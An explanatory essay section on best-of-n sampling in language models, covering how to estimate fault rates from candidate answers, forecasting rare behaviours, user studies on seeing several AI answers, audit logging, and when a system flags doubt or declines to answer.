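A single answer without a given fault rules out almost no rate of that fault. If sixteen candidates are all free of it, we can rule out a rate above 17% with 95% confidence, but only for that prompt. For larger n, this upper limit is close to 3/n.

The formula requires an unselected sample, so it doesn't apply to returned answers. The 15 discarded candidates aren't a fair sample either, because the system has removed the winner. In the example above, 32% of them would be faulty, compared with 30% of all candidates. A developer can get a fair sample by examining all 16 candidates or by picking one without looking at the scores. The first candidate will do if the system numbers candidates in the order it starts them, not the order they finish.

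Answers to the same prompt tend to share faults, so discarded candidates give less information about the average fault rate than the same number of independent answers would. If a team collects 16 candidates for each of 1,000 prompts, and the correlation between faults in two answers to the same prompt is 0.5, the 16,000 candidates give about as much information about that average as 1,900 independent ones. Examining one candidate from each of many prompts is a better way to estimate the average. Reading all 16 is more useful for finding prompts on which the model behaves badly only some of the time.

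### Faults too rare to appear in the sample

Counting can't estimate the probability of a fault that is much rarer than one in the number of samples, because the count is almost always zero. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that a count of zero can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. A service that handles billions of requests may still produce such faults.

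Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the risk by measuring how likely each test prompt is to produce the unwanted behaviour, even if it never does so in a single try. Most of the danger comes from the few worst prompts, so they study how the highest probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases:

1. They measure the probability p of the behaviour for each prompt, by repeated sampling or from the model's token probabilities.
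2. They convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which stretches out the differences between small probabilities.
3. They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of how rare such a high score is among the prompts.
4. They extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 typically produces the behaviour 0.1% of the time, and the worst in 1,000 does so 1% of the time. Then −log p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If each further tenfold increase in prompts also cuts it by a third, the worst prompt in 10,000 will produce the behaviour about 5% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 13%.

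The researchers used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. The forecasts depend heavily on which prompts are in the test set, and the researchers assume that later users will send similar ones.

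Sixteen candidates are too few to measure a probability of 0.1% for one prompt, because the smallest nonzero rate they can show is 1 in 16. They can still show which prompts are worth sampling thousands more times.

Other methods direct the extra sampling towards the fault. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause a set of answers partway through, use the model's internal activations to judge which are most likely to end in the fault, and draw more of the remaining samples from those. They then weight the results to correct for this oversampling.

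*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes splitting a rare event into stages. If 1% of samples reach a first warning level, 1% of those reach a second and 1% of those show the fault, the fault's probability is one in a million. A developer can estimate each 1% from a few thousand samples, but would need millions to count the fault directly. *PosteriorBench* (2026) covers the related task of producing realistic examples of a rare behaviour, so that developers can see what a failure might look like.

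### What people do with several answers

Experiments suggest that showing users the disagreement among candidates makes them more cautious but not much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In a 2024 online experiment, 252 people in the United States and Britain read one, two or three AI-written passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. People who saw conflicting passages rated the AI's ability lower. Their scores on questions about the content were similar to other participants' scores, but were higher after the researchers adjusted for how many of the passages were correct.

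Two passages helped understanding and three harmed it, probably because people skimmed or followed the majority. Of the people whose first answer differed from the AI's, 54 out of 57 switched when there was only one passage or all the passages agreed. When three passages split two to one, 71% switched to a correct majority and 69% to an incorrect one. Conflicting passages made people less willing to follow the AI, by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. The experiment used only one question, so the effect may differ for other subjects.

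Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, found a similar pattern in a Japanese-language experiment with 348 people. Each person made 50 predictions about someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. In the main study, people saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, each right 70% of the time. Average accuracy on income was 70.6% with one adviser and 73.7% with three. Median accuracy on dating rose from 64% to 68%, and accuracy on reoffending did not change significantly. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

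Unanimous advice was hard to resist. On the income task with three advisers, people who started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time when all the advisers were wrong, compared with 60% when one dissented. But dissent also made people less willing to accept correct advice. When the majority was right and the person's first answer was wrong, people switched 90% of the time if the advisers were unanimous and 46% if they were split. With five advisers, a three-to-two split didn't improve accuracy.

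These advisers were simple statistical models with explanations written by GPT-4o, so the percentages may not apply to 16 candidates from one language model. Such candidates could mislead people more because they tend to share errors.

In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) came closer to best-of-n by showing 19 people either one or ten GPT-4 answers to the same question. They found no significant effect on trust or workload, but with so few participants they could easily have missed one. In interviews, several participants valued being able to cross-check the answers. One said that after seeing the same main answer every time, "I wouldn't even check Google". Another thought that varied answers showed how much the model knew.

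A confidence score may not help much either. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's real accuracy but didn't improve their decisions. If an AI is right on 70% of the answers marked "70% confident", users still don't know which 30% are wrong. A warning is therefore most useful when the user can act on it, such as by checking a source or asking an expert.

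### Logging and auditing

A best-of-n system should record the score of every candidate, which one it returned, and the versions of the generator and verifier. It should also record the temperature and, where possible, which candidates gave the same answer. This takes very little space. Sixteen scores of 4 bytes each take 64 bytes, so the scores for a billion prompts need 64 gigabytes. The full texts take far more space and carry the privacy risks described in the previous section. A company could keep the texts for a random 1% of prompts, restrict who can read them, and delete them after a fixed period. If a user deletes a conversation, the company should delete its discarded candidates too.

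To measure the generator's fault rate, a developer can pick 300 prompts at random, then pick one candidate at random from each, which may be the winner. Reviewers should not know the scores or which candidates the system returned. If they find no faults, the rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. At five minutes per candidate, the audit takes 25 hours, and difficult material may need an expert. A second audit of 300 returned answers gives the system's fault rate. If the first audit finds 30 faults and the second finds one, the verifier is filtering out most faults, and the developer should test a change of verifier as thoroughly as a new model.

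The developer should separately review cases in which the verifier overruled a large majority of the candidates, because these are the most likely to show whether it discards right answers. They are not a random sample, so the developer should leave them out of the estimated fault rate. Both audits require people to read users' messages, which raises a privacy problem. Using test prompts, or messages from users who have agreed to a review, avoids most of this problem but may miss faults that occur only in ordinary use.

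### Showing doubt and declining to answer

In the opening example, the system could add a line such as "4 of 16 drafts gave this answer, and 9 gave A." Counting numerical or multiple-choice answers takes almost no compute. For free text, a model has to compare the returned answer with the other 15 candidates. If the answer is long, the system may need to check each claim separately against every candidate, so ten claims would require 150 checks.

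I would not have the system tell users when all the candidates agree. A "16 of 16 agree" label would encourage users to trust the errors that all the candidates share. A warning that appears only when candidates disagree is safer, although users may come to treat its absence as reassurance.

Showing a rival answer gives the user something specific to check. The rival should be the highest-scoring candidate whose answer differs from the chosen one, because the second-highest scorer may give the same answer. The rival takes extra time to read and must pass the safety filter. In a shared document or a saved conversation, it may also expose personal details to others.

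Sometimes the system should give no answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and no answer scores 0, the system should answer only when its chance of being right is above 80%. In the opening example, it should return A when the verifier chooses A, which is then 84% likely to be right, and decline when the verifier chooses B, which is then only 50% likely to be right. This rule needs real probabilities, so the developer has to combine the scores and the split into one estimate and check it on labelled examples. A fixed cutoff of 80% agreement would have let through GPT-4.1's answers to the science questions, though nearly half of those answers were wrong.

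Declining also throws away right answers, half of them in the cases where the verifier chooses B. The system can often do something more useful than decline, such as ask what the user meant, look up a source or draw more candidates. More candidates will not help if they all share an error. Passing the question to a person may resolve it, but costs more and lets someone else read the prompt, so the system should ask the user first.
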